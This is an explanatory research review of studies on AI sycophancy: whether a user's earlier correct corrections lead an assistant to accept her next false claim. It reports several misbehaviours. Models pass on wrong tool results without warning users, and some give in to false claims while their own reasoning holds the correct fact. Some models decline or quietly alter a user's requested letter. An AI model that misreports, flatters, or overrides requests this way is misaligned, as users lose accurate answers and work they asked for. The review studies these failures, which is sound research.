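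AI agents can notice a problem, do extra work, and still pass on the wrong answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly altered what three tools returned to 14 models: a web search, a second AI that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. When the search results contained a plausible wrong answer, the models passed it on 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the tool. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 did somewhat better on a smaller set of search questions, but still gave up 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

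Nearly all the models called the code tool more often when its results were wrong, so they were not saving effort. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. These models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they passed on a wrong calculation, and in 64% to 73% of those runs they had written down the correct value. Across search and code, only 4% of the final answers that repeated a wrong result included a warning to the user. An experimenter who counted only tool calls would conclude that these models had checked carefully.

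Six of the models also received the same wrong content as information from the user. They passed on 40% of the wrong calculations that came from the code tool but only 2% of those that came from the user. For search results, the source made almost no difference (75% and 77%). This may be because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned, although the two set-ups also differed in whether the model had access to tools. The lunch rule is a fact to look up, so the search figures are the better guide if the assistant doesn't remember it well.

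### When a user's claim prompts a check

A claim from a user can also make a model more careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) had agents decide whether to act on something that other things might depend on. In one version, the user said that nothing depended on it, and the agent's own search result then either confirmed this or showed one exception.

When the user made the claim, 27 agents acted 95% of the time if it was true and 28% or 29% of the time if it was false. Without the claim, the same agents acted 83% of the time when nothing depended on the item and 67% to 69% of the time when something did. Stating the claim therefore widened the gap in how often they acted between safe and unsafe cases by about 50 points. The agents seem to have compared the claim with the search result.

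These agents already had evidence against the claim, whereas the designer's assistant would have to find the 50% limit. The user in these tasks also had no track record. If three good catches led an assistant to treat the next claim as settled, it would lose this benefit, and the share of false claims it acted on would rise from 28%.

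## Learning "the user is right" as a pattern from many examples

After the designer's three corrections, the conversation shows a user who was right each time and an assistant that wrote "you're right" each time. If the assistant then agrees about the lunches, it may have inferred that she is reliable. Or it may just be continuing a pattern in which the user makes claims and the assistant confirms them, without estimating her reliability.

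A language model can learn "the user is right" as a pattern because it is trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, and most text continues the way it began. A model that reads five English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate the sixth. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from its context while its weights stay fixed. Many-shot conditioning is in-context learning with dozens or hundreds of examples, and a user who works with an assistant for months could supply that many without meaning to.

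### What a run of agreement is an example of

The effect of each extra example depends on which pattern the model learns. Suppose the assistant in the conversation agrees at some fixed rate, whatever the user says, and every rate is equally likely beforehand. This is the same uniform prior used earlier for the user's accuracy. After n agreements in a row, the chance that the next reply is an objection is 1/(n + 2), so doubling a long run roughly halves that chance. The chance approximately follows a power law, falling in proportion to n^−α with α = 1. If α were 0.5, halving the chance would take four times as many examples. Either way, the first few examples have the largest effect.

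Suppose an assistant is either a yes-man that agrees with everything or a checker that tests each claim. As long as the user is right, both give nearly the same replies, so the replies are weak evidence of which kind the assistant is. Suppose also that the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 5% of false ones, and that the assistant has a 10% chance of being a yes-man at the start. Each time the assistant confirms a true claim, the odds that it is a yes-man rise by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

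| True claims confirmed so far | Fixed rate of agreeing: chance of an objection next | Two kinds of assistant: probability of a yes-man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 11% |
| 10 | 8% | 16% |
| 100 | 1% | 95% |

One false claim that the assistant accepts multiplies the odds that it is a yes-man by 20, as much as 58 true ones do. So if a model treats the conversation in the second way, three good catches should barely affect how it answers the message about lunches, but one false claim that it accepted earlier could affect the answer a lot. If the model treats the conversation in the first way, it makes no difference whether the earlier claims were true.

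These calculations describe an ideal reasoner, and real models may follow neither. There are signs that real models copy patterns. Small models continuing a list of coin tosses followed it closely even when it hardly changed their direct estimates. In the peer quizzes, some models gave more wrong answers after rounds full of wrong answers.

### Examples with a correct user in the prompt

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the designer's situation in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, although they mainly studied how to adjust sycophancy by altering a model's internal activations. For comparison, they also placed worked examples before a test question in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In the "honest agreement" examples, a user suggests the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model reasons through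 it and agrees. In the "anti-sycophancy" examples, the user suggests a wrong answer and the model gives the correct one.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of questions: claims about language tasks (NLPClaim), scenarios in which a user's preference may conflict with the facts (Feedback), and mathematics. The table shows how often each model chose the user's wrong answer.

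| Questions and model | No examples | 3 honest agreement | 8 honest agreement | 3 anti-sycophancy | 8 anti-sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPClaim, Gemma 2 | 74.4% | 62.2% | 74.4% | 43.9% | 74.4% |
| NLPClaim, Qwen 2.5 | 45.1% | 42.7% | 39.0% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| NLPClaim, Llama 3.1 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Feedback, Gemma 2 | 56.9% | 27.6% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 56.9% |
| Feedback, Qwen 2.5 | 81.9% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 44.0% | 31.9% |
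| Feedback, Llama 3.1 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 62.3% | 72.8% | 80.7% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 | 20.0% | 28.6% | 20.0% | 18.6% | 14.3% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 | 17.7% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 27.4% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 | 15.9% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Honest agreement mostly lowered sycophancy. With three examples, the rate fell in seven of the nine rows, stayed the same in one and rose in one (Gemma on mathematics). With eight, it fell in seven and rose in none. The average drop was about 11 points with three examples and 13 with eight, though more than half of that came from Qwen on Feedback. Several of the other drops are tiny. Judging by the percentages, Llama seems to have answered only 44 mathematics questions, so its drop from 15.9% to 13.6% would be a single question.

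The anti-sycophancy examples were less dependable. Adding three examples lowered the rate in five rows and raised it in three, while adding eight lowered it in three rows and raised it in three others. On NLPClaim, Qwen and Llama adopted the user's wrong answer more often after seeing examples of a model correcting a mistaken user.

Some of these figures are hard to trust. Gemma's rate on NLPClaim is 74.4% in three of the five conditions, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The rates without examples also differ greatly from the rates Chen, Feng and colleagues report elsewhere for the same models without steering, such as 57.1% instead of 20.0% for Gemma on mathematics. Against those other baselines, eight honest-agreement examples still lower the rate in seven rows, but they raise Gemma's from 61.0% to 74.4% on NLPClaim and from 25.0% to 38.8% on Feedback.

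The general direction is still surprising. A model that inferred from eight correct suggestions that the user was reliable should have trusted the ninth more, and a model that copied agreement should have agreed again. The most likely explanation is that the models copied something else, perhaps the pattern of working out the answer before giving it, since each example contains a step-by-step argument that ends in the correct answer. In that case, the user's opinion would have had little effect. Examples with the same reasoning but no user opinion would test this. If they lowered sycophancy just as much, the user's correct opinions in the honest-agreement examples would have contributed nothing to the reduction.

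Eight examples are also very few for a study of many-shot conditioning. In the calculation with two kinds of assistant, the probability of a yes-man is below 16% after eight true claims and reaches 95% only after a hundred. An effect that appears after months of shared work might not show up in this study.

### Training on users who are always right

Fine-tuning on correct users had the opposite effect. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (*Selective Generalization*, 2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on problems about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. In some examples, the user asked for the answer. In the rest, the user proposed a correct answer and asked the assistant to confirm it, so no example showed an assistant accepting a false claim.

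The model got better at these problems and at related arithmetic that the examples never mentioned. It also confirmed more wrong answers about greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. This effect was larger for mathematics than for capitals or medicine, and its size varied widely between training runs. Azarbal and colleagues counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked plainly, so ignorance doesn't explain the increase.

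They then tried to prevent the habit by adding examples in which the assistant corrects a mistaken user. Corrections about capital cities did not stop the model from confirming wrong divisors; only corrections of wrong divisors did. The habit of agreeing spread across subjects more easily than the habit of correcting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) dropped the plain requests and trained the same kind of model on 1,000 examples in which the user proposes a correct answer. In one, the user asks whether the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32, and the assistant calls the user's reasoning impeccable before working through the steps. The trained model confirmed wrong answers more often than a model whose training included corrections.

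The order of those replies may matter. A model writes from beginning to end, so a model trained on them learns to give its verdict before doing the arithmetic. In the honest-agreement examples, the reasoning comes first. This difference may partly explain why one set of examples with correct users made models more sycophantic and the other mostly made them less so, although the experiments also used different models and questions, and differed in whether the weights changed.

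### Giving the model another reason to agree

Wichers and colleagues found that they could weaken the habit without changing any of the replies. Inoculation prompting works in three steps:

1. Add a sentence to each training question that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct."
2. Train the model on the original replies.
3. Remove the sentence when people use the model.

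Most sentences that asserted the user was correct, or told the model to act as if this were so, reduced sycophancy on divisors and on other tasks. Most also slightly reduced accuracy on divisor problems. Wichers and colleagues sketch the mechanism in a formula:

change in the behaviour under ordinary prompts = k × (level the training rewards − level the untrained model shows with the added sentence)

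The value k measures how much of the change from training carries over to prompts without the sentence. Suppose a model confirms 20% of wrong answers, the training rewards confirming all of them, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises the rate by 80 points, to 100%. If the added sentence alone makes the untrained model confirm 90%, training adds only 10 points, and the rate without the sentence ends at 30%. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, on traits such as brevity and playfulness, k was close to 1.

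The formula fits the divisor results only roughly. Sentences that made the untrained model more sycophantic generally gave better protection, with a correlation of 0.57, but three that made it very sycophantic gave little protection. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one sentence made it much less effective. Telling the model to praise the user reduced its later praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. When the training questions had no added sentence, warning the trained model at test time that the user might be wrong helped only slightly.

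So what a model learns from a series of correct users depends on whether something else in the text explains the agreement, as the instruction in the added sentence does. Without that sentence, the examples fit both "confirm what is correct" and "confirm whatever the user proposes", and the small model moved towards the second.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, induced the habit in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters by training them on only about 20 examples, repeated at least ten times. They discarded runs that failed to produce sycophancy, so their results don't show how often 20 examples are enough. They wanted to find out how consistency training affects a model that already has the habit. This training rewards a model for giving consistent answers across different samples or phrasings, mostly without reference to a correct answer.

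Only 25% of 174 such runs reduced the sycophancy. It rose by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions and barely changed in the instruction-trained versions (−0.2). The sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise. Because they were already so consistent, training that rewarded consistency did little to discourage them.

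### Why training does not settle what happens in a conversation

These users were always right, but each training example is a separate conversation, so the model never sees the same person being right twice. It can learn that users in general are right, or that an assistant's job is to confirm, but not that one particular user deserves more trust than another.

Training is also a much stronger influence than reading. For the smaller models in Africa and Mani, 20 examples repeated ten times meant about 200 adjustments to the model, each making the recorded reply more likely. A model that reads three confirmations in its context is not adjusted, and the effect ends with the conversation. The training results show that examples of correct users can teach a model to confirm wrong answers. They don't show whether three or three hundred such examples in a single context would do the same, and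 the only direct evidence above, with three and eight examples, mostly suggests they would not.

However, the two could combine. A model that already tends to confirm claims because of its training would need fewer examples in the conversation to do it again.

### Inside the model

If a model handled correct and mistaken users in exactly the same way, a run of justified agreement might strengthen the process that later produces unjustified agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for overlap between the two kinds of agreement on simple arithmetic and factual questions. For each kind, they averaged the model's internal activations over examples of it and subtracted the average over other examples, which gave a direction in the space of activations. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated.

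In the model's early layers, roughly 2 to 10, the activation directions for agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Activations in those layers separated agreement from disagreement but did not show whether the agreement was justified. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

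Finding separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement does not prove that separate mechanisms produce them, because a model that represents truth would show different directions for false and true claims even if a single process produced the agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore added or subtracted each direction while the model was answering. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B accept more false claims and left its acceptance of true ones nearly unchanged. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement made it reject true claims, with little effect on false ones.

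This test is weaker than it looks, because the model began by accepting practically every true claim and no false ones. Adding a general tendency to agree could only have raised its acceptance of false claims, and removing that tendency could only have lowered its acceptance of true ones, so one shared mechanism could have produced both results. The effects persisted after the experimenters removed the part of each direction that overlapped with the others, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms.

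In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how a user's opinion affects a model's answer layer by layer. They took factual questions that a model answered correctly without a user's opinion but wrongly after the user suggested a wrong option. They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to influence the outcome around layer 12, but the model did not select an answer until layer 17.

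A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, carried the opinion in those earlier layers. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, more heads were involved. Eight of the top ten heads were the same when the question had no multiple-choice options. When a user asked only "Are you sure?", a different group of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

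The experiment tested only wrong opinions, so it can't show whether the same heads also carry correct ones. They probably do, since they act before the model has selected an answer, and this would match the near-identical early directions in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. This suggests that the model uses the same components to represent a user's opinion whether it is right or wrong, and that later stages respond differently to true and false claims.

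That later difference may not protect the designer, because Vennemeyer and colleagues included only questions the model could answer correctly. If the assistant has only weakly learned the 50% limit, it may have no internal signal that marks her rule as false. Neither experiment gave the user a track record. Repeating the second one after a series of correct claims would show whether the opinion heads then carry the user's next claim more strongly, or whether the record has its effect elsewhere in the model.

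### Telling copying from trust

Two users with opposite records in one conversation would help separate the two routes. Suppose the designer shares the chat with a business partner. She makes ten claims, all correct, and the assistant confirms them. He makes ten similar claims, all wrong, and the assistant corrects them. The experimenter then makes two copies of the conversation. In one, the designer answers an open question with four options, and in the other, her partner gives the same answer.

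A model that judges each speaker by their own record should give the answer a 92% probability when she says it and 8% when he does. A model that copies the overall rate of agreement should agree with either of them about half the time, because it has seen 10 confirmations in 20 replies.

A large gap between the two users would rule out this simple kind of copying, but the model could still be copying a more selective pattern, in which the assistant confirms her claims and corrects his. It could continue that pattern without estimating who is reliable. To exclude this, the experimenter has to separate the user's accuracy from the assistant's reactions. They can script the assistant's earlier turns and put receipts in the context to show who was right.

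| Earlier turns | If the model copies replies | If the model judges the user |
|---|---|---|
| User always right, assistant confirms each claim | More agreement | More agreement |
| User always right, assistant records each claim without comment | No change | More agreement |
| User always wrong, assistant accepts each claim | More agreement | Less agreement |
| User always right and confirmed, then a newcomer makes the target claim | More agreement with the newcomer | Little or no change |

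The two routes predict the same thing in the first row, which resembles an ordinary helpful conversation. The second row is the cleanest comparison, because there is no agreement to copy and the assistant has made no mistakes that might lead it to doubt itself. In the third row, receipts that expose the assistant's earlier errors could make it more careful with everyone, so less agreement there would be weaker evidence that it had judged this user. The newcomer case tests whether a habit of agreeing carries over to someone other than the person who prompted it. If the designer's partner joined the chat for the first time and made the claim about lunches, her three catches would be no reason to believe him.

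## What long conversations with users show

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied how often a user was right earlier in a conversation and then had the same user make a false claim. There is therefore no direct evidence yet on whether three good catches would make an assistant more likely to accept the designer's rule about lunches.

Several studies come close to testing whether a user's record of being right makes models check new claims less. The stated records in Shapira and colleagues belong to outside sources, and the paired histories in Chu and Huang belong to work partners. Chen and colleagues, who traced users' opinions through the layers of a model, measured more sycophancy over several rounds than in one in all three models they tested. But this comparison can't separate the effect of a user's record from the effect of a longer conversation. In *TrustMI*,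 Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) made six models rely more or less on users' claims that the models couldn't verify, but they did so by altering the models' internal activations, not the users' records. Training a small model on users who are always right made it confirm more wrong answers, but this changes the model itself, not the conversation.

A long conversation contains more than the user's record of being right. The user may argue, the text gets longer, the system may store notes about her, and the assistant makes mistakes. Researchers have studied each of these, and any of them could affect how an assistant responds to the message about lunches.

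### One claim pressed many times

Most tests of sycophancy over several turns have a user dispute one answer repeatedly. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked three small models multiple-choice questions and followed each answer with one, three or seven challenges. The user said the answer was wrong, asked "Are you sure?", cited other people's opinions or stated a wrong answer as fact. When the user said its answers were wrong, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% to 30% by the seventh challenge. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29% after one such challenge to 5% after seven. Guessing would have scored about 10% on the Llama questions, so the challenges drove the model away from the correct answer rather than merely confusing it.

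At each challenge, Claude Haiku changed about 10% of the answers it had initially gotten right and up to 50% of those it had initially gotten wrong. That difference is sensible, but if each challenge independently overturned 10% of the remaining correct answers, fewer than half would be left after seven challenges.

Unlike the scripts in *TRUTH DECAY*, the simulated user in *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responds to what the model says. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a sincerely mistaken user who reads each reply and makes a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The conversations start from 100 questions based on a false premise and 100 based on a stereotype. A model "collapses" when it asserts the false belief in its own voice as a general truth, so a vague or partial concession doesn't count.

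| Model | Never stated the fact | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The first three columns of figures cover the factual questions. The collapse rates there include the cases in the first column, where the model didn't state the correct fact in its first reply and so couldn't abandon it later. Without those cases, GPT-5.6 Terra abandoned 63 of the 98 facts it had stated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 91 of 94. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own. A human who labelled 100 of the replies agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time.

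Tang and colleagues rightly conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, but these figures don't show that models become more likely to give way as an argument goes on, because a cumulative rate can only rise. That would require each further stretch of pressure to overturn a larger share of the remaining correct answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share fell. It gave way by turn 10 in 20 of the 58 conversations where it still held its position after turn 5, but by turn 20 in only 2 of the 30 where it still held after turn 15. It may simply have lost the facts it was least sure of first. Gemini 3.1 Pro did seem to weaken, losing about half of its correct positions by turn 5 and 42 of the remaining 49 by turn 10.

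In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors under the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal, still said so at turn 9, and agreed with the user at turn 12. In its written reasoning at turn 12, the model called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. When Gemini and DeepSeek gave in on factual questions, the correct fact still appeared in their reasoning 83% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, it appeared in half of the cases where the model gave in and had written any reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* had found almost no gap between reasoning and answers in models that handle images, so reading a model's reasoning may reveal more in a long argument than that result suggested. However, the fact's presence in the reasoning is weaker evidence that the model still believed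 it, because the model could have copied it from its own earlier replies.

The model gave a weaker reply after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of appeals to logic and 22% of plain disagreements. A model weighing evidence should have changed its replies more in response to arguments than to emotional appeals. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering.

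This pressure doesn't give the user a record of being right. The user in *SPINE* is wrong about the same thing at every turn, and repeating a claim 25 times should add almost nothing to the first statement unless she brings new evidence. *FIGS* (2026), another test of sycophancy over many turns, describes these conversations as near-continuous cross-examination. The designer, by contrast, never argues with the assistant. It agreed with her three times because she was right, and she states her rule about lunches once. A model that holds out for 25 turns against a stubborn stranger might still accept a passing remark from someone it has had good reason to agree with all afternoon, and a model that gives in under pressure might not accept that remark.

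However, a user can create a false record of being right by pressuring the model. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a session in which a student insisted on the wrong answer to a statistics question. ChatGPT gave the right answer several times, but reversed itself three times when the student repeated the question or objected, and finally apologised and gave the student's answer. If the student then asked about something else, the conversation the model read would include ChatGPT's concession that the student had been right.

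### Two weeks of real conversation

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which 38 US students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions for two weeks. Each student had a single continuous conversation, with an average of 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens.

Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted these from Reddit posts in which forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation in the context, with a short profile based on that conversation, or with unrelated synthetic text of the same length. The table gives the change in percentage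 points for the three models that became more sycophantic even with the unrelated text.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Unrelated text | Student's conversation | Student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 started at 36% and rose by 2 percentage points with the conversation and by 33 with the profile. GPT 5.1 started at 41% and did not change significantly with either.

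The unrelated text is the most useful part of the design because it contained nothing about the student, so its effect on a model can't come from knowing her. It accounts for the whole effect of the real conversation on GPT 4.1 Mini and 9 of the 12 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An experimenter who credited the difference between a long conversation and an empty one to the user's good record would have been mostly wrong about both models. For Llama 4 Scout, the student's own content seems to account for 10 points. But the model produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic texts and 38% of the real conversations, and Jain and colleagues had to exclude those cases, so the figures for synthetic texts and real conversations are based on different sets of students.

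Length may not fully explain the effect of even the synthetic text. Jain and colleagues assembled that text from short ChatGPT-generated conversations in which an assistant supplies facts and helps with writing. A model that reads thousands of words of an assistant doing as it is asked may continue in that manner, and a long encyclopedia article might have had a different effect. A fair test of a user's record needs to compare the conversation containing that record with one that is equally long and in which the assistant is equally helpful.

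The profiles were much shorter than the conversations but had the largest effects on three of the models, so length can't explain those effects. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profiles' content.

The students presumably caught the chatbot in some mistakes over the two weeks, but nobody counted how often they were right. The test questions also called for a moral judgement about the user herself, and an assistant that spares a student's feelings about a quarrel with a friend may still tell her that she has the tax rules wrong. On political topics, the same students rated how closely explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their views. The match improved only when the model could work out those views, and having the conversation in the context made no significant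 difference by itself. So one kind of sycophancy rose with almost any text, while the other depended on what the text revealed about the user, as any effect of her track record would have to.

### What a stored memory keeps

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. These notes, like summaries of long chats, can leave out the details of what the user was right about.

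In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models sets of such notes, each followed by a question that called for an objective answer. In the 200 cases that tested for sycophancy, the notes recorded a user's belief, part of her identity or her claimed expertise. The median model failed 97.8% of these cases, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59%.

These rates overstate how often an ordinary answer would go wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. If GPT-5.2 failed 59% of cases under that rule, its failure rate for single answers is between 26% and 59%. For the median model, the range is 72% to 97.8%. These rates are still high, and switching the notes off substantially reduced the failures.

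The cases with claimed expertise come closest to giving the user a stated record of being right. Models failed 92.0% of them on average, compared with 92.4% of the cases where the note recorded only a belief. Both rates are so close to 100% that the comparison could easily miss a real effect of expertise. Claimed expertise is also not a record of having been right.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of stored notes with those of the conversations they came from. They simulated short chats in which a user voices a misconception, then asked the model a question to which the misconception suggests a wrong answer. In one condition, the model's context contained the chat itself. In the others, it contained a few notes made from the chat by one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep). The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from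 a correct answer to the one the user's mistake suggested.

| Questions | Chat in the context | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral judgement | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

The notes did far more harm than the full conversation. Bensal and colleagues trace much of this to what the systems leave out. A system may record the user's belief but drop the assistant's explanation of why it is wrong. On the moral questions, when the simulated assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, the average rate under Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Under Zep, whose notes seem to keep more of the assistant's side, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the criticism and withdrew her claim, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

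They also measured the effect of the notes separately from that of the accompanying instructions, which Jain and colleagues could not do. Replacing the chat with notes multiplied sycophancy by about 2.4 on the science questions and 1.6 on the moral ones, while using the memory system's prompt multiplied it by about 1.8 and 1.3.

In one condition, the user was right about science questions that the model had answered wrongly on its own. With the plain chat in the context, the user's belief led the model to the right answer in about 40% of these cases. An incorrect user with an equally supportive assistant made it abandon only 2.8% of its correct answers. Perhaps the model could tell good information from bad, but its wrong answers were probably also its least certain ones, and models change uncertain answers more easily whether or not the user is right. The correct user was right about the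 test question itself, so the condition measures whether models accept good information but doesn't show how they would treat her next claim.

A note can also make a user's record look broader than it is. For example, "Knows her business finances well" could be based on the three errors the designer caught, but it would seem to cover her claims about lunches too.

### When the conversation moves the model

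A model's view of the target claim can also change during a conversation for reasons unrelated to who has been right. Geng, Chen and colleagues (*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, 2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it by presenting information, GPT-5 changed its position 72.7% of the time.

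Models also changed their positions after reading, when there was no user to please. After long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% when it gathered its own material on the topics. Reasonable people disagree on these questions, so a model that reads a good argument may be right to change its mind, but a conversation can't change the correct answer to a question about a tax rule.

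Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two rounds to ten and found that most of the change in models' stated positions came early, while their choices of action kept shifting as the conversation went on. An assistant might therefore still state the 50% limit correctly late in a conversation but be more likely than before to delete it from a formula. In that case, checking its edits to the spreadsheet would be a better test than asking it about the rule.

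*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked the internal directions that separate true statements from false ones. In a conversation about chakras that reinforced misleading ideas, these directions shifted for questions on that topic. They moved much of the way back after one more exchange, in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its own earlier replies. A real change in belief would probably not reverse so quickly, so the shift looks more like role-play. A long series of friendly corrections might also lead a model to play a role.

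Conversation history can also make a model less willing to do what the user wants. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. Depending on the conversation, the executive remained sure of the decision, wavered, or came to regret it. He then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to take the employee back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in 4 of 45 conversations, Kimi K2.6 in 26, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models also received the same requests with no history, and they wrote all 130 letters.

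Most of the models that held back asked the executive to explain or reconsider, and nearly all of those replies cited things he had said earlier. Others wrote the letters but didn't follow the request faithfully. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote 44 of the 45 letters but made unrequested changes to 29 of them, usually adding an apology or a conciliatory tone.

The models gave weight to a position they had built up with the user and used it to resist his new instruction, rather than giving way to whatever he said last. If the designer and the assistant had discussed the 50% limit while setting up the meals column, the assistant might be more likely to keep the formula than if it had only the number. But her three catches involved no such discussion and established only a routine in which she points at a cell and the assistant changes it. Her message about lunches fits that routine.

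### The user's successes are the assistant's mistakes

Every mistake the designer caught was the assistant's own. An experiment that gives a user a record of good corrections therefore also gives the model a record of errors, which a quiz with peers doesn't have to do.

Errors in the context can by themselves make a model's later work worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted mistakes in the record of a model's own earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of mistakes rose, and the length of the text did not fully explain the drop. Larger models handled the length better but not the mistakes. The models tested answered without writing out their reasoning first, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

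That experiment had no user to defer to. If the assistant accepts the false rule about lunches after making three mistakes, it may just be making another mistake rather than deferring to the user.

A mistake might do less harm once it has been repaired. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers established this effect using planted histories and no working environment, so they could not distinguish a mistake in the record from a mistake in the world. The designer's case separates the two, because the duplicate ticket is gone from the spreadsheet but the conversation about it remains.

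A mistake can still harm a model's later answers after the model has recognised it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft of a number puzzle and looked only at cases where they had correctly declared the draft wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did with no draft, while models in the Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes did better than without one. The designer's assistant also admitted each mistake, but whether that helps probably depends on the model.

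*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a narrower effect. It tested seven open models on difficult science questions when the context contained a wrong answer from the user or from the model itself. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a mistake from the context. With four options and one such mistake, about a third of wrong choices would match it by chance. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one. Such copying requires the mistake and the new question to share a possible answer, which a question about a duplicated ticket and one about a tax rule don't.

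A model's own earlier answers, by contrast, make it more resistant to advice. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), wrong advice turned between 28% and 40% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones when the model had no earlier turn. When its own correct reasoning and answer were replayed as its previous turn, a short note naming a wrong option changed only 1.9% of correct answers to wrong ones, and a note with a false argument changed 20.5%. The model also accepted fewer good corrections. A short note with the right answer fixed 80.2% of wrong answers when there was no earlier turn, but only 23.3% when the model's own reasoning came before the note.

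The designer's message gives no argument, so an assistant that had written out the reason for the 50% when it built the formula might well stand by that figure. Having already taken a position on the claim would make it less likely to give in. Nobody has measured whether this still holds when the assistant has also been shown to be wrong about three other things in the same conversation.

A user who points out the error can undo some of the damage, at least on the same question. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models that answer questions about a video as clues arrive over several turns. For models including GPT-4.1, final accuracy was about the same whether the user said an earlier answer was wrong or the model's earlier replies were deleted. So a correction may leave the model roughly where it would have been without its mistake on that question. But the lunch rule is a new question,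 and the correction is still in the context as a sign of who tends to be right.

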